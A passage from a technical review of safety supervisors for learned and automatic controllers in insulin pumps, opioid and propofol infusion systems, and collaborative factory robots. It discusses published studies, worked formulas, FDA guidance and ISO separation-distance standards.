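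The shield also depends on the patient following its advice. When simulated patients accepted only half of the recommendations, the gain across all types of diabetes fell from 5.6 points to 5.0 for PPO-Lag and from 9.2 to 2.9 for another algorithm, CRPO.

### Penalties that leave unsafe doses possible

The predictive shield makes the actions it flags less likely but does not forbid them. It adds a negative penalty β to the logarithm of the probability the controller gives each flagged action, then rescales all the probabilities so that they total 1. For each algorithm, Kwon and colleagues tried β values of −5, −10 and −15 and chose the one that worked best in validation runs.

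Suppose the controller gives a dangerous bolus a 90% chance and no bolus a 10% chance. A penalty of −5 multiplies the first figure by e⁻⁵, or about 0.0067, which reduces it to 0.006. After rescaling, the dangerous bolus has a probability of

0.006 / (0.006 + 0.1) ≈ 5.7%

The figure is about 0.04% with β at −10 and about 0.0003% with β at −15. The strongest penalty is nearly a ban, but 5.7% is high for a controller that makes 288 decisions a day.

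Kwon and colleagues want to discourage risky actions while keeping alternatives available. This makes some sense when the forecasts are unreliable, because under an absolute ban every false alarm would rule out a safe action. But if the shield flags every available action, it subtracts the same amount from each, and rescaling restores the original probabilities exactly. The shield also checks only the boluses that the controller rates most likely, so penalising those makes every unchecked bolus relatively more likely, including any that would be worse.

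### Switched off between 60 and 80

The predictive check also stops when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, leaving the controller to act by itself. Kwon and colleagues found that, near the boundary, small forecast errors caused the shield to make repeated, unnecessary corrections, such as recommending rescue carbohydrate.

The problem is real, but a supervisor for low glucose is most needed between 60 and 80. Someone at 78 and falling, with insulin still active, is in more danger than someone steady at 130, yet the forecast protects only the second person. The harm was limited in these simulations because the simulator rejects boluses when glucose is below 70. Between 70 and 80, the bolus cap may have helped if it stayed on. A device without the simulator's rule would have a wider gap in protection. An alternative would be to keep blocking insulin throughout the zone and suspend only the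 carbohydrate recommendations, since those caused the repeated corrections.

### A guarantee with a large "if"

Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about low glucose. Suppose that, with probability at least 1 − α, the predictor never overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL during the forecast. If the shield approves an action because forecast glucose stays at or above 80 mg/dL, true glucose stays at or above 70 mg/dL over the same period with probability at least 1 − α.

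The proof only subtracts the 10 mg/dL margin from 80 to get 70, but its premise is much harder to satisfy. The margin is roughly twice the typical error in the main accuracy test, but smaller than the average error for every age group with type 1 diabetes in the appendix. Some errors are underestimates, and an error of 30 mg/dL matters less when glucose is 250 than when it is 85. Still, α could be large for a child with type 1 diabetes, in which case the theorem guarantees very little.

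Even a perfect forecast would cover only two hours. Unlike the predictive filters described earlier, this shield does not require the forecast to end in a state known to be safe, so it can allow a dose that causes low glucose in the third hour. It also lacks the cruise governor's guarantee that an acceptable action will exist at the next step. Because of these weaknesses, the soft penalties and the gap between 60 and 80, the shield cannot enforce a constraint at every point in time. The experiments support a narrower claim, that the shield improves average outcomes in simulation, often by a lot.

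### Three other safety layers

Three other studies put a safety layer around a learned insulin controller or a planner that uses a learned model. They are *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), and *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025). All three used Simglucose, an open-source version of a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal tests.

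| Study | Virtual patients | In range, with layer | Below 70 mg/dL, with layer | Without layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 10 adults | 72.5% | 1.6% | 70.0% in range, 1.4% low |
| Huang and colleagues | 10 children | 55.2% | 3.2% | 53.2% in range, 3.5% low |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 adults and adolescents | 77.6% | 3.8% | Not reported |
| Zhao and colleagues | 30, of all ages | 87.5% (median) | 0.75% (median) | Not reported |

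The rows are not a ranking, because the meals, training and test lengths differed.

Only Huang and colleagues report results with and without the safety layer. Their layer simulates 30 possible dose sequences over the next 30 minutes, discards any in which predicted glucose falls below 54 mg/dL, and takes the first dose of the best remaining sequence. If none remains, a backup formula scales the controller's dose up or down.

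In adults, this "safety limiter" mainly reduced high glucose. Time between 54 and 70 mg/dL rose slightly, from 1.32% to 1.52%, and time below 54 hardly changed. The limiter may not have reduced low glucose partly because its 30-minute forecast ends before a dose of insulin has had most of its effect. The limiter also supplied examples for the controller to learn from during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of what it blocked.

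In children, the complete learned system kept glucose in range 55% of the time, against 66% for a standard dosing formula that received information about each meal in advance. Huang and colleagues treat this result as a failure, and for overall control it was. But the learned system was better at keeping glucose above the lower limit, with 3.2% low glucose against 8.0% for the standard formula.

Zhao and colleagues combine a reward that discourages extreme glucose levels with a module that adjusts each dose afterwards. Huang and colleagues' backup uses the same formula. If G is the latest reading and G′ the one before, the module multiplies the dose by

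(G / 112.5) × (G / G′)²

with further reductions at night. At 100 mg/dL, after a reading of 105, the multiplier is about 0.81, which cuts the dose by a fifth. At 200, after a reading of 190, it is about 1.97 and nearly doubles the dose. The formula takes no account of active insulin, so it could add to a dose when earlier insulin was about to bring glucose down anyway. Zhao and colleagues limit the damage by stopping insulin whenever the reading is below 80, while Huang and colleagues' version waits until 54.

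The results were the best of the three. No virtual patient spent more than 2.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL over 10 days, and none had a severe low. But the controller was not tested without the module, so the good results may be due to the controller itself, which never chose a dose above 0.52 units.

### Bounds on the dose are not bounds on glucose

Zhang and colleagues' safety layer is the easiest to verify. A planner uses a learned model to propose a dose every five minutes, and the layer moves it to the nearest value that is between 0 and 3 units and within 0.75 units of the previous dose.

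Anyone can check that the layer enforces these limits, but the limits may not protect the patient. For someone whose glucose falls by 50 mg/dL per unit, a single permitted dose of 3 units lowers it by 150 mg/dL. The limit on changes can also prevent the pump from stopping immediately. After a dose of 3 units, the next three doses must be at least 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75 units, a further 4.5 units in total, however fast glucose is falling. A rule that limited only increases would avoid this.

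Zhang and colleagues state that the bounds do not guarantee safe glucose. In their tests, three reinforcement learners that worked through the same layer left glucose low for 10 to 20 percentage points more of the time than the main planner did. In the run that Zhang and colleagues analysed, the layer changed every dose the planner proposed, by an average of 1.7 units, which is about ten times the average dose the system delivered in its ordinary tests. Bounds adapted to each patient's insulin sensitivity cut the share of changed doses to 72% and reduced time below 70 mg/dL from 3.8% to 3.2%.

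Results also varied widely between patients. The two worst-affected of the ten spent 11.0% of the time below 70 mg/dL. When 5% of sensor readings went missing at random, the average time below 70 mg/dL rose to 9.2%, and for the two worst-affected patients it reached 37.4%, or about nine hours a day. A supervisor meant to keep each wearer within a limit should be judged on figures like these, which most of the other studies don't report.

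### What virtual patients leave out

These four simulation studies provide less evidence than four independent studies would. Simglucose contains 30 virtual patients, and Kwon and colleagues adapted the same 30 for their own simulator, so an error in the underlying equations could affect all four studies. The shield's predictor also learned from the same simulator it was later tested on, an advantage it would not have with a real patient.

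A controller can learn to rely on the regular habits of virtual patients. One controller in a study by Zhao and colleagues gave its largest morning doses about half an hour before breakfast and the morning snack, although it had no information about meals. They suggest that it had learned the meal times, which varied by no more than 30 minutes. Dosing before a meal gives insulin time to work, and the virtual patient always ate. A real person who slept late or skipped breakfast would get the insulin without eating soon afterward.

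Unexpected meals also make glucose harder to control. When Zhang and colleagues added a 90-gram meal without telling the controller, time in range fell from 77.6% to 63.8% and time below 70 mg/dL rose from 3.8% to 6.9%. Their forecast range, meant to contain the true glucose level 90% of the time, widened from 49 to 62 mg/dL and still contained it only 87% of the time, so a safety margin of 10 mg/dL looks small.

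Exercise, illness, stress and hormones can all change how much a unit of insulin lowers blood glucose. Some simulators include a few of these effects. Kwon and colleagues' simulator has equations for exercise and daily rhythms, for instance, but they warn that acute stress or an unannounced meal could invalidate the shield's forecasts. Real equipment also fails in ways that random noise does not imitate, such as when a sensor reads low for an hour because the wearer is lying on it.

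Deng, Arao and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation*, tried to make virtual patients more realistic. They fitted a model that includes exercise to each of six people with type 1 diabetes, using seven weeks of glucose, insulin, meal and heart-rate records. The models fit the glucose patterns better when quantities such as insulin sensitivity could vary over time. A controller that suits someone in the first week may therefore face a distribution shift by the seventh.

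Deng and colleagues then trained controllers for two of the six people on stored data, which avoids experiments on patients. The training methods keep doses close to those in the records, which reduces the risk that a controller relies on its estimates for doses nobody took. In the fitted models, the learned doses led to safer glucose levels than those in the records. But the two people never received the learned doses, so the comparison depends on the models correctly predicting their effects. The records were also averaged into hourly points, which could hide a short, dangerous low.

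## Anesthesia and pain-relief pumps: limiting a drug whose effect lags

Like insulin, the opioids and anesthetics that hospital pumps deliver keep acting after the pump stops. A pump that gives opioids for pain can still stop as its fallback, because an overdose can kill, while a missed dose usually causes only pain. A pump that keeps a patient unconscious during surgery cannot simply stop, because the patient may wake up.

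### A pain pump with an interlock

In patient-controlled analgesia, a pump delivers an opioid such as morphine into a vein at a low, steady rate, and the patient presses a button for an extra dose. Too much opioid slows breathing and can stop it. The controller is partly human, as in the F-16, and the patient can't judge how close the drug is to stopping their breathing.

Patient-controlled pain-relief pumps already limit the number of doses. In *A Safety Argument Strategy for PCA Closed-Loop Systems*, Feng, King and colleagues (2014) list several ways a patient can still overdose. Staff may program the pump wrongly, load the wrong concentration or overestimate what the patient can tolerate, or someone other than the patient may press the button. The last is especially dangerous because a patient who has had too much usually becomes too drowsy to press the button, which prevents further doses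 unless someone else presses it.

To detect an overdose, staff use a pulse oximeter, a finger clip that measures how much oxygen the blood carries. But a nurse looks after several patients and hears many false alarms, so help may come late. An interlock is a supervisor that reads the oximeter and stops the pump automatically. *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia* describes such a pump for pain after surgery. It gives 1 milligram of morphine per request, pauses when oxygen saturation or pulse rate crosses a safety threshold, and makes the patient wait longer between doses after it restarts.

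### The delay budget

An interlock has to stop the pump before the patient's condition becomes critical. *Model-Driven Safety Analysis of Closed-Loop Medical Systems* (Pajic, Mangharam and colleagues, 2012) analyses whether it does, and *Physiological Closed-loop Controllers for MDCPS* (Mangharam and Pappas) gives the team's figures. The team divides oxygen saturation into safe, alarming and critical regions. The interlock orders the pump to stop when the patient enters the alarming region, and the total delay after that must be shorter than the time the patient takes to reach the critical region.

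| Delay | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Oximeter reading | 1 s |
| Network | 0.5 s |
| Supervisor's decision | 0.2 s |
| Pump's processing | 0.1 s |
| Pump coming to a stop | 2 s |
| Drug taking effect in the patient | 10 s |
| Total | 13.8 s |

In the simplest patient model, saturation falls quickly at first and then levels off towards a floor M. If α is the rate of the fall, H₁ the alarm threshold and H₂ the critical level, the time available is

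t_crit = (1/α) ln[(H₁ − M) / (H₂ − M)]

Suppose the alarm threshold is 90%, the critical level is 80%, and α is 0.02 per second. If saturation is falling toward a floor of 60%, the patient takes about 20 seconds to cross the alarming region, and the pump stops in time. A larger overdose with a floor of 40% leaves only 11 seconds, which is too short. Raising the alarm threshold to 93% would extend this to 14 seconds, which is just enough, but the pump would also stop more often for patients in no danger.

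The ten seconds allowed for the drug is the least convincing entry. Intravenous morphine takes many minutes to reach its full effect on breathing, so a realistic delay would be much longer than the others. Mangharam and Pappas (2012) leave it out of the sum in another version of the slides, for a total of 3.8 seconds. Low oxygen saturation is also a late sign of slow breathing, especially in a patient receiving extra oxygen. An interlock for morphine therefore needs to account for the drug already in the body, as an insulin pump does with active insulin.

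Pajic and colleagues check the timing in two stages. They first get the delays from a detailed simulation of the pump, oximeter, supervisor and patient. They then build a simpler model from states and clocks and run it through a model checker, software that checks every sequence of events the model allows. They show that the simpler model is conservative about timing, so a proof about it also holds for the detailed one. According to Mangharam and Pappas, the checker confirmed that the modeled patient never reaches the critical region.

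Murugesan, Sokolsky and colleagues extend this kind of proof to a detailed pump design in *Linking abstract analysis to concrete design*. They prove that the pump eventually stops once saturation falls below 90%, and that the patient then recovers if no caregiver restarts the pump too soon. To make the detailed design match the simpler model, they blocked functions that the model lacked, such as a command to pause the infusion, so the proof does not cover a pump in a hospital that uses that command.

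### Permission that expires

If the interlock sends its stop command over a network, the command may never arrive. Mangharam and Pappas instead have the pump run only while it keeps receiving messages. Each message, which Feng and colleagues call a "ticket", lets the pump infuse for a limited time. If the network fails, the last ticket expires and the pump stops.

Each ticket must expire soon enough that the patient would still be safe if they began to deteriorate just after the supervisor issued it. In the example with 20 seconds available, the other delays take 13.8 seconds, so the ticket can last about 6 seconds. If the supervisor sends a new one every 2 seconds, the pump keeps running when one or two messages are lost but stops during a longer outage.

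Feng and colleagues argue that a pump with tickets poses no greater risk of overdose than an ordinary one, because a ticket can stop an infusion but can't start one or raise its rate. If the pump handles tickets correctly, the patient gets no more drug than an ordinary pump would have given, even when a ticket is badly wrong. But Feng and colleagues warn that caregivers who trust the interlock may check on patients less often or prescribe more aggressively, which could undo this advantage. Their argument also doesn't cover undertreatment, and a patient whose network connection keeps dropping will be in pain.

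*Dependability enhancing mechanisms for integrated clinical environments* describes a more flexible version, designed by Kim and colleagues. Their supervisor sends each device a list of future commands instead of a single one. A device that receives no new list works through the old one until it reaches a fail-safe mode at the end. That mode doesn't have to be "off", which matters for drugs that a patient can't safely go without.

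### Keeping a patient unconscious

Anesthesiologists infuse the drug propofol into a vein to make a patient unconscious. An automatic system measures the depth of unconsciousness and adjusts the infusion. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and a monitor reduces the signal to an index. On the bispectral index, a common one, 100 corresponds to normal wakefulness and 0 to no electrical activity in the brain. Anesthesiologists usually aim for an index between 40 and 60 during surgery.

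The index is only an estimate. *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Pyeatt and colleagues, 2014) explains that facial muscle activity can raise it, and that rapid fluctuations tend to reflect too little pain relief, which more propofol would not fix. The monitor can smooth the signal over 15 or 30 seconds, but this adds to the delay.

Too much propofol depresses breathing and blood pressure, while too little may let the patient become aware during the operation, which can be severely traumatic. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.13% of patients become aware. A dose that keeps a patient unconscious at rest may also suddenly be too small when the surgeon makes an incision.

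The standard model divides the body into three compartments: the blood plasma, tissues that exchange the drug with it quickly, and tissues that do so slowly. A further equation describes the lag between the plasma concentration C_p and the concentration C_e at the site where the drug acts:

dC_e/dt = k (C_p − C_e)

If the drug's concentration is 6 micrograms per millilitre in the plasma and 3 in the brain, the brain concentration keeps rising after the pump stops, until it equals the falling plasma concentration. Moore and colleagues put the delay between an infusion and its effect at more than two minutes in some cases.

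The last part of the model gives the size of the effect, as a fraction of its maximum:

E = C_e^γ / (EC₅₀^γ + C_e^γ)

Here EC₅₀ is the concentration that produces half the maximum effect, and γ sets how steeply the effect increases around that concentration. Each effect has its own EC₅₀, which can make a safe dose hard to find. Yousefi, van Heusden and colleagues (2018), in *Reducing Conservatism in Model-Invariant Safety-Preserving Control of Propofol Anesthesia Using Falsification*, cite a study of 12 patients aged 70 to 85 in which EC₅₀ was about 2 micrograms per millilitre for the fall in blood pressure and more than 7 for unconsciousness. With γ at 2, a concentration of 4 would produce 80% of the maximum effect on blood pressure but only about 25% of the maximum effect on consciousness. Those patients received propofol alone, whereas in ordinary practice an opioid given with it greatly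 reduces the amount of propofol needed for unconsciousness.

### One limit for ten different patients

Yousefi and colleagues place a supervisor between a conventional controller and the pump. It enforces three kinds of limit:

- The modelled drug concentration in each of the three compartments stays between 0 and 10 milligrams per litre.
- The infusion rate stays between 0 and 600 millilitres an hour.
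- Blood pressure falls by no more than a set percentage from the patient's starting level.

The first two come from *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, in which van Heusden, West and colleagues based their limits on propofol's therapeutic range.

Yousefi and colleagues compute the safe set over a chosen period using flat-sided shapes and a backward recursion, much like the cruise governor's. While the state is inside the set, the supervisor leaves the controller's infusion rate unchanged. At the edge, it substitutes the permitted rate that moves the state most directly back inside. A smoother variant blends the two rates, giving the safe one more weight as the state nears the edge.

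Holding the infusion down could also cause the controller to set the rate far too high once the supervisor's limit no longer applies. The controller is a PID controller, which responds partly to the accumulated difference between the target and the measured index, and that total keeps growing while the infusion is limited. Yousefi and colleagues include a standard correction that prevents this buildup.

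The harder problem is that nobody knows in advance how a particular patient will respond. Yousefi and colleagues assume that a standard model, adjusted for the patient's characteristics, predicts how the drug spreads through the body, and that only its effect on blood pressure is unknown. Ionescu, Ayvaz and colleagues give some support for this split in *In-silico evaluation of three control methodologies with model adaptation*, where they report that the spread of the drug is mostly similar between patients but the effect of a given dose varies widely.

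Yousefi and colleagues represent the unknown part with models fitted to 10 at-risk patients whose blood pressure needed continuous monitoring through a line in an artery. The supervisor permits only states that are safe under every model. It also acts on the largest fall in blood pressure that any model predicts.

A single infusion rate can protect every modelled patient because the limits that matter are all upper limits, and giving less drug helps meet each of them. Van Heusden and colleagues' therapeutic range was also meant to guard against underdosing, but the lower limit on concentration here is zero, so nothing in the supervisor keeps the patient unconscious. Adding a minimum depth of anesthesia would make the problem much harder, since a resistant patient might need more drug when a sensitive one needed less, and no single rate would suit both.

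### Discarding models that the patient contradicts

The overlap of ten safe sets can be very small, because one unusually sensitive patient restricts the dose for everyone. Yousefi and colleagues therefore compare each model's predictions with the patient's measured blood pressure during the infusion. If a prediction is off by more than 17 percentage points, the supervisor discards that model and recomputes the overlap without it. They chose 17 because it was the largest error any model made on its own patient.

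Suppose three models predict falls of 15%, 30% and 50% after a few minutes, and the measured fall is 20%. The third prediction is 30 points too high, so the supervisor discards that model. The largest remaining prediction is then 30%, which leaves room for more propofol under a limit of 50%.

Ruling out models that don't fit the patient is safer than trying to identify the true one, because the supervisor relaxes its limits only when it has evidence. If the blood-pressure signal drops out, the supervisor discards no models and its limits stay as strict as before. Wrong readings are more dangerous, since they could lead it to discard the model that fits the patient. Yousefi and colleagues assume that such outliers have already been removed.

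They tried the discarding step on blood pressure recorded from real patients and found that the first few minutes of data were enough to rule out the outlying models. They tested the complete system only in simulation, on the nine patients for whom they also had a model of unconsciousness. The table shows how many reached adequate anesthesia under each version of the supervisor.

| What the supervisor knows | Largest permitted fall in blood pressure | Simulated patients adequately anesthetised |
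|---|---|---|
| The patient's own model | 30% or 40% | Not all |
| The patient's own model | 50% | All nine |
| Only that the patient matches one of the models | 50% | A minority |
| The same, but it discards contradicted models | 50% | All nine |

Discarding models recovered almost everything lost to uncertainty. But the first row shows a problem with the limit itself, because even a supervisor with perfect knowledge of each patient could not keep the fall in blood pressure within 40% and still anesthetize all nine. Yousefi and colleagues used 50% in the later tests because it was achievable, but a fall of that size is well beyond what anesthesiologists normally like to see. A clinician would often give a second drug to raise the blood pressure, which a supervisor that controls only propofol cannot do.

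The test was also easier than real use, because every simulated patient matched one of the supervisor's models exactly. Yousefi and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and acknowledge that a real patient may match none. With only ten models, such mismatches are likely to be common. If the next patient comes from the same population, the chance that they are more sensitive than all ten is 1 in 11. The guarantee does not cover such a patient, although the supervisor might still protect them.

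Moore and colleagues point out that a patient's response to propofol also changes over time, so any description of it stays accurate only for a limited period. A model that the supervisor rightly discards in the fifth minute might accurately describe the same patient after an hour of surgery and some blood loss. A supervisor for long operations would therefore need a way to restore discarded models.

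### A reinforcement learner in human volunteers

The changing response is also the main argument for a learned controller, because a controller with fixed settings may suit one patient at one depth of anesthesia and do badly when either changes. Conventional controllers have worked reasonably well. One gave satisfactory anesthesia in a group of 100 surgical patients, according to Moore and colleagues, but others made the index swing above and below its target.

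Moore and colleagues developed a reinforcement learner, tested it on simulated patients and then used it to control propofol in healthy volunteers at Stanford. They knew of no earlier use of reinforcement learning in anesthesia. An earlier report, *Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Propofol Anesthesia* (Moore, Panousis and colleagues, 2010), describes the control as accurate and stable compared with published results for other systems.

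This is stronger evidence than simulation, and most of the learned insulin controllers were never tested on people. However, a comparison with published figures is weaker than a trial that assigns patients to one controller or the other, because the people and conditions differ. The volunteers were also healthy and not undergoing surgery, which made them much easier to keep safe than the at-risk patients whose blood pressure concerned Yousefi and colleagues. Moore and colleagues call for more rigorous clinical study.

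The study's stated aims and rationale include no separate supervisor between the learner and the pump. Yousefi and colleagues used a supervisor, but with a conventional controller. In principle, a supervisor like theirs could be combined with the learner. The learner could then adapt to the patient within the blood-pressure limit, but its designers would still have to prevent it from giving too little of the drug.

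### What American guidance asks of these devices

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers devices that measure something in the body and automatically adjust a treatment in response. Its examples include ventilators, insulin pumps and propofol systems guided by brain signals. The guidance is not binding, and manufacturers must determine and justify which of its recommendations apply to their device. It makes no specific recommendations about machine learning, but FDA advises developers of learned controllers to discuss their design and test plans with the agency.

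According to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy, FDA defines a "fallback mode" as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. This is narrower than a supervisor's fallback action. A controller that proposes too much propofol for an unusually sensitive patient may be working as designed, with no fault to detect. A manufacturer therefore needs dose limits as well as a fallback mode.

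The definition allows a fallback mode that keeps infusing the drug. *Automatic control of arterial blood pressure* suggests a fixed infusion rate within set limits, with loud alarms. A similar mode would suit propofol better than stopping would, because a moderate steady rate is likely to keep the patient unconscious for a few minutes while the anesthesiologist takes over. But the right rate depends on the patient and on what the surgeon is doing, so a fixed rate is safe only for a short time.

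The alarm is therefore as important as the infusion rate. FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it, and of complacency, which Uber's operator in Tempe also showed.

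## Factory robots that share space with workers

A robot arm has a better fallback than a propofol pump because it can usually stop within a fraction of a second and stay still for as long as necessary. Factories have traditionally relied on this by fencing robots in and stopping them when someone opens the gate, but a fence isn't practical when a worker and an arm have to share a bench.

ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2016), sets rules for robots that share space with workers and gives two main ways to protect someone near a moving arm. "Speed and separation monitoring" keeps the arm far enough away that it can stop before the person reaches it. "Power and force limiting" allows contact but keeps it too gentle to injure the person.

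*Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes how factory cells apply the first method. A laser scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm runs at full speed while both are clear, slows steadily as someone crosses the warning field, and stops if they enter the protective field. This works regardless of what software moves the arm, so the same equipment could supervise a learned controller. However, the method takes up floor space and slows the work.

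### The protective separation distance

The specification defines the shortest distance it permits between a person and any hazardous moving part of the robot. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives the formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

- S_h is how far the person could move towards the robot while it reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is how far it travels while braking.
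- C is how far a body part can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the person's position and the robot's.

Suppose a person walks towards an arm at 1.6 m/s, the speed engineers assume when the person's actual speed isn't measured. The arm is approaching at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then stops in 0.3 seconds at constant deceleration. The last three terms add up to 0.2 metres.

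| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| C + Z_d + Z_r | Assumed | 0.20 m |
| S_p | Total | 1.09 m |

The person's movement makes up more than half of the total. The calculation resembles the following-distance rule for cars, except that the person never slows down. If a heavier load doubled the stopping time to 0.6 seconds, the arm would need 1.72 metres.

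A supervisor can also use the formula in reverse to find how fast the arm may move at a given distance. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) gives the result for constant deceleration a, reaction time T, human speed v_h and a combined margin C:

v_max = √(v_h² + a²T² + 2a(S − C)) − aT − v_h

With the numbers above, the arm may approach at 1 m/s when it is 1.09 metres away and at 0.52 m/s when it is 0.7 metres away, and it must be stationary at 0.36 metres. Reducing the speed linearly with distance between 1.09 and 0.36 metres stays within this limit, which suits a scanner with two fields.

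Calculating a safe distance between robot and worker requires accurate stopping data. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres, before allowing for the sensor, for an arm that moves at up to 5 m/s and stops in 0.1 seconds. But it assumes a braking distance of 5 centimetres, and an arm slowing steadily from 5 m/s to a stop in 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres. Correcting this raises the calculated distance to about 0.44 metres.

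### What changed in 2025

ISO (2025) moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for complete robot applications and cells. The separation formula is now in a "normative" annex, which makes it binding, according to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026). The contact limits, which cover 29 regions of the body, are in an "informative" annex that serves as guidance, but the main text refers to them and requires measurements of force and pressure. ISO still lists ISO/TS 15066 as published but due for revision.

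The new edition does not use the term "collaborative robot". ISO reasons that only a whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the program, can be collaborative, because a gentle arm holding a knife is still dangerous. Retraining a learned controller changes what the robot does, and arguably changes the application that engineers assessed, so they may have to assess it again. A supervisor that makes any commanded motion safe would reduce how much they have to reassess.

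The standard also requires safety function settings to be protected, including with checksums that reveal unauthorized changes. A learned controller should likewise be unable to change its supervisor's settings.

### A stop that is always ready

A fixed zone treats a person standing still at its edge and a person reaching for the arm alike. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) replace the zone with a calculation that follows the person. Their controller is a reinforcement learner that chooses a new target position for the arm's joints every 200 milliseconds. Between those choices, the supervisor, which they call a shield, repeats these steps every 4 milliseconds:

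1. It computes everywhere each part of the person's body could be at each moment until the arm could come to rest, given the latest measurements and a maximum speed of 2 m/s.
2. It computes the space the arm would sweep through if it took one more short step towards the learner's target and then braked to a stop.
3. If the two regions never overlap before the arm is at rest, the arm takes the step.
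4. If they do overlap, the arm follows the stop that the shield verified in the previous cycle.

The shield encloses each limb and each section of the arm in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends, because a computer can quickly check whether two capsules overlap. A check takes about half a millisecond on average.

The arm always has a verified plan to follow, as in the model predictive shielding described in the first section. It starts at rest and takes each step only if it has a verified way to stop afterwards. If the next check fails, that stop is still valid, because the verification covered every movement the person could make before the arm came to rest.

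Frequent checks also let the arm work closer to people. A person moving at 2 m/s covers 40 centimetres in 200 milliseconds but less than 1 centimetre in 4 milliseconds. A shield that approved the learner's whole 200-millisecond action at once would have to leave those 40 centimetres in addition to the room needed for the arm to stop.

### Training with and without the shield

Thumm and Althoff tested the method in simulation on a six-jointed arm mounted on a worktable. The simulated person replayed a motion-capture recording of someone walking up to a table and using a wrench, with the position and start time varied at random. They ran one experiment in which the arm's goal was random and another in which the person blocked the shortest path to the goal.

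| Experiment | Collisions without shield | Dangerous collisions with shield | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | About 20% of episodes | None | About 65% with or without the shield |
| Person in the way | Almost every episode at first, about 25% later | None | Only the shielded learner learned to go around the person |

With random goals, the shielded learner improved slightly more slowly. About 10% of its episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff count as a safe collision. Another 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the goal.

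In the second experiment, the shield helped the learner succeed. A collision ended the episode, so the unshielded learner rarely got far enough to find the way around. As in the cruise-control section, supervision helped by sparing the learner useless experience.

As with the cruise governor, the absence of violations mainly confirms that the software implements the proof. One recording is also a narrow sample of human behaviour. *Human-Robot Gym* (Thumm, Trost and Althoff, 2023) provides a broader test with eight tasks, including handing over objects and lifting a board together, and 8 to 15 recordings for each. The recorded people can wait for the robot to finish its part, but they do not flinch or dodge as live people might.

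Frequent emergency braking wears the machinery and is unpleasant for people working nearby. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) trained an arm to reach for targets near a person, and the shield intervened on 2.5% of the learner's steps. They then checked the learner's entire action in advance and, if it was likely to trigger a stop, replaced it with a random safe action or a nearby safe one. Interventions fell to about 0.25% of steps, with little or no loss of performance. The shield stayed on, so the safety guarantee did not depend on choosing the right replacement. They also ran the trained controllers on a real arm.

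Simply penalising the learner for each intervention worked less well. In a separate navigation task, a small penalty had no effect, while one ten times as large made the learner avoid interventions but perform worse at the task.

### Braking without leaving the path

Many recent robot controllers learn by imitating people. A diffusion policy, for example, starts from random noise and refines it into a short sequence of actions like those in its demonstrations. Such a policy performs badly in situations unlike its demonstrations, a problem called distribution shift, and a safety supervisor can create such a situation by making the robot swerve around a person.

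Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, made the robot slow down or stop along the path its learned policy had chosen. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm looks much like one in the demonstrations. They compared this method, PACS, with a control barrier function on three simulated tasks in which a ball moved around the table. Each policy had learned from 200 demonstrations.

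| Method | Lifting a block | Moving a can | Fitting a square nut | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Control barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, no contact allowed | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

PACS performed far better than the barrier function but clearly worse than having no supervisor. Much of this shortfall seems to come from the way PACS turns the policy's actions into smooth motion, because a version with the filter off averaged only 70%. The braking itself appears to have reduced performance very little.

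Römer and colleagues also tested PACS on real robot arms working with people. One sorted blocks while a person reached into the same area, another took blocks from a moving hand, and the third put a fork of food into a person's mouth. PACS ran 1,000 times a second, and its success rate on hardware was 37% higher than the reactive filters'.

A barrier function can enforce safety limits without pushing the arm far off its path. In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) tested two versions on a UR10e industrial arm. The version that adjusted speed and restricted detours had 63% less average path error than the other. Both versions use the person's measured acceleration, because assuming a constant walking speed can make the robot stop unnecessarily.

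### Allowing contact below an energy limit

A robot that must stop before anyone touches it cannot take part in a normal handover. The early contact mode in *Human-Robot Gym* slowed the arm to 5 millimetres per second before any possible contact. At that speed, the arm takes 20 seconds to move 10 centimetres.

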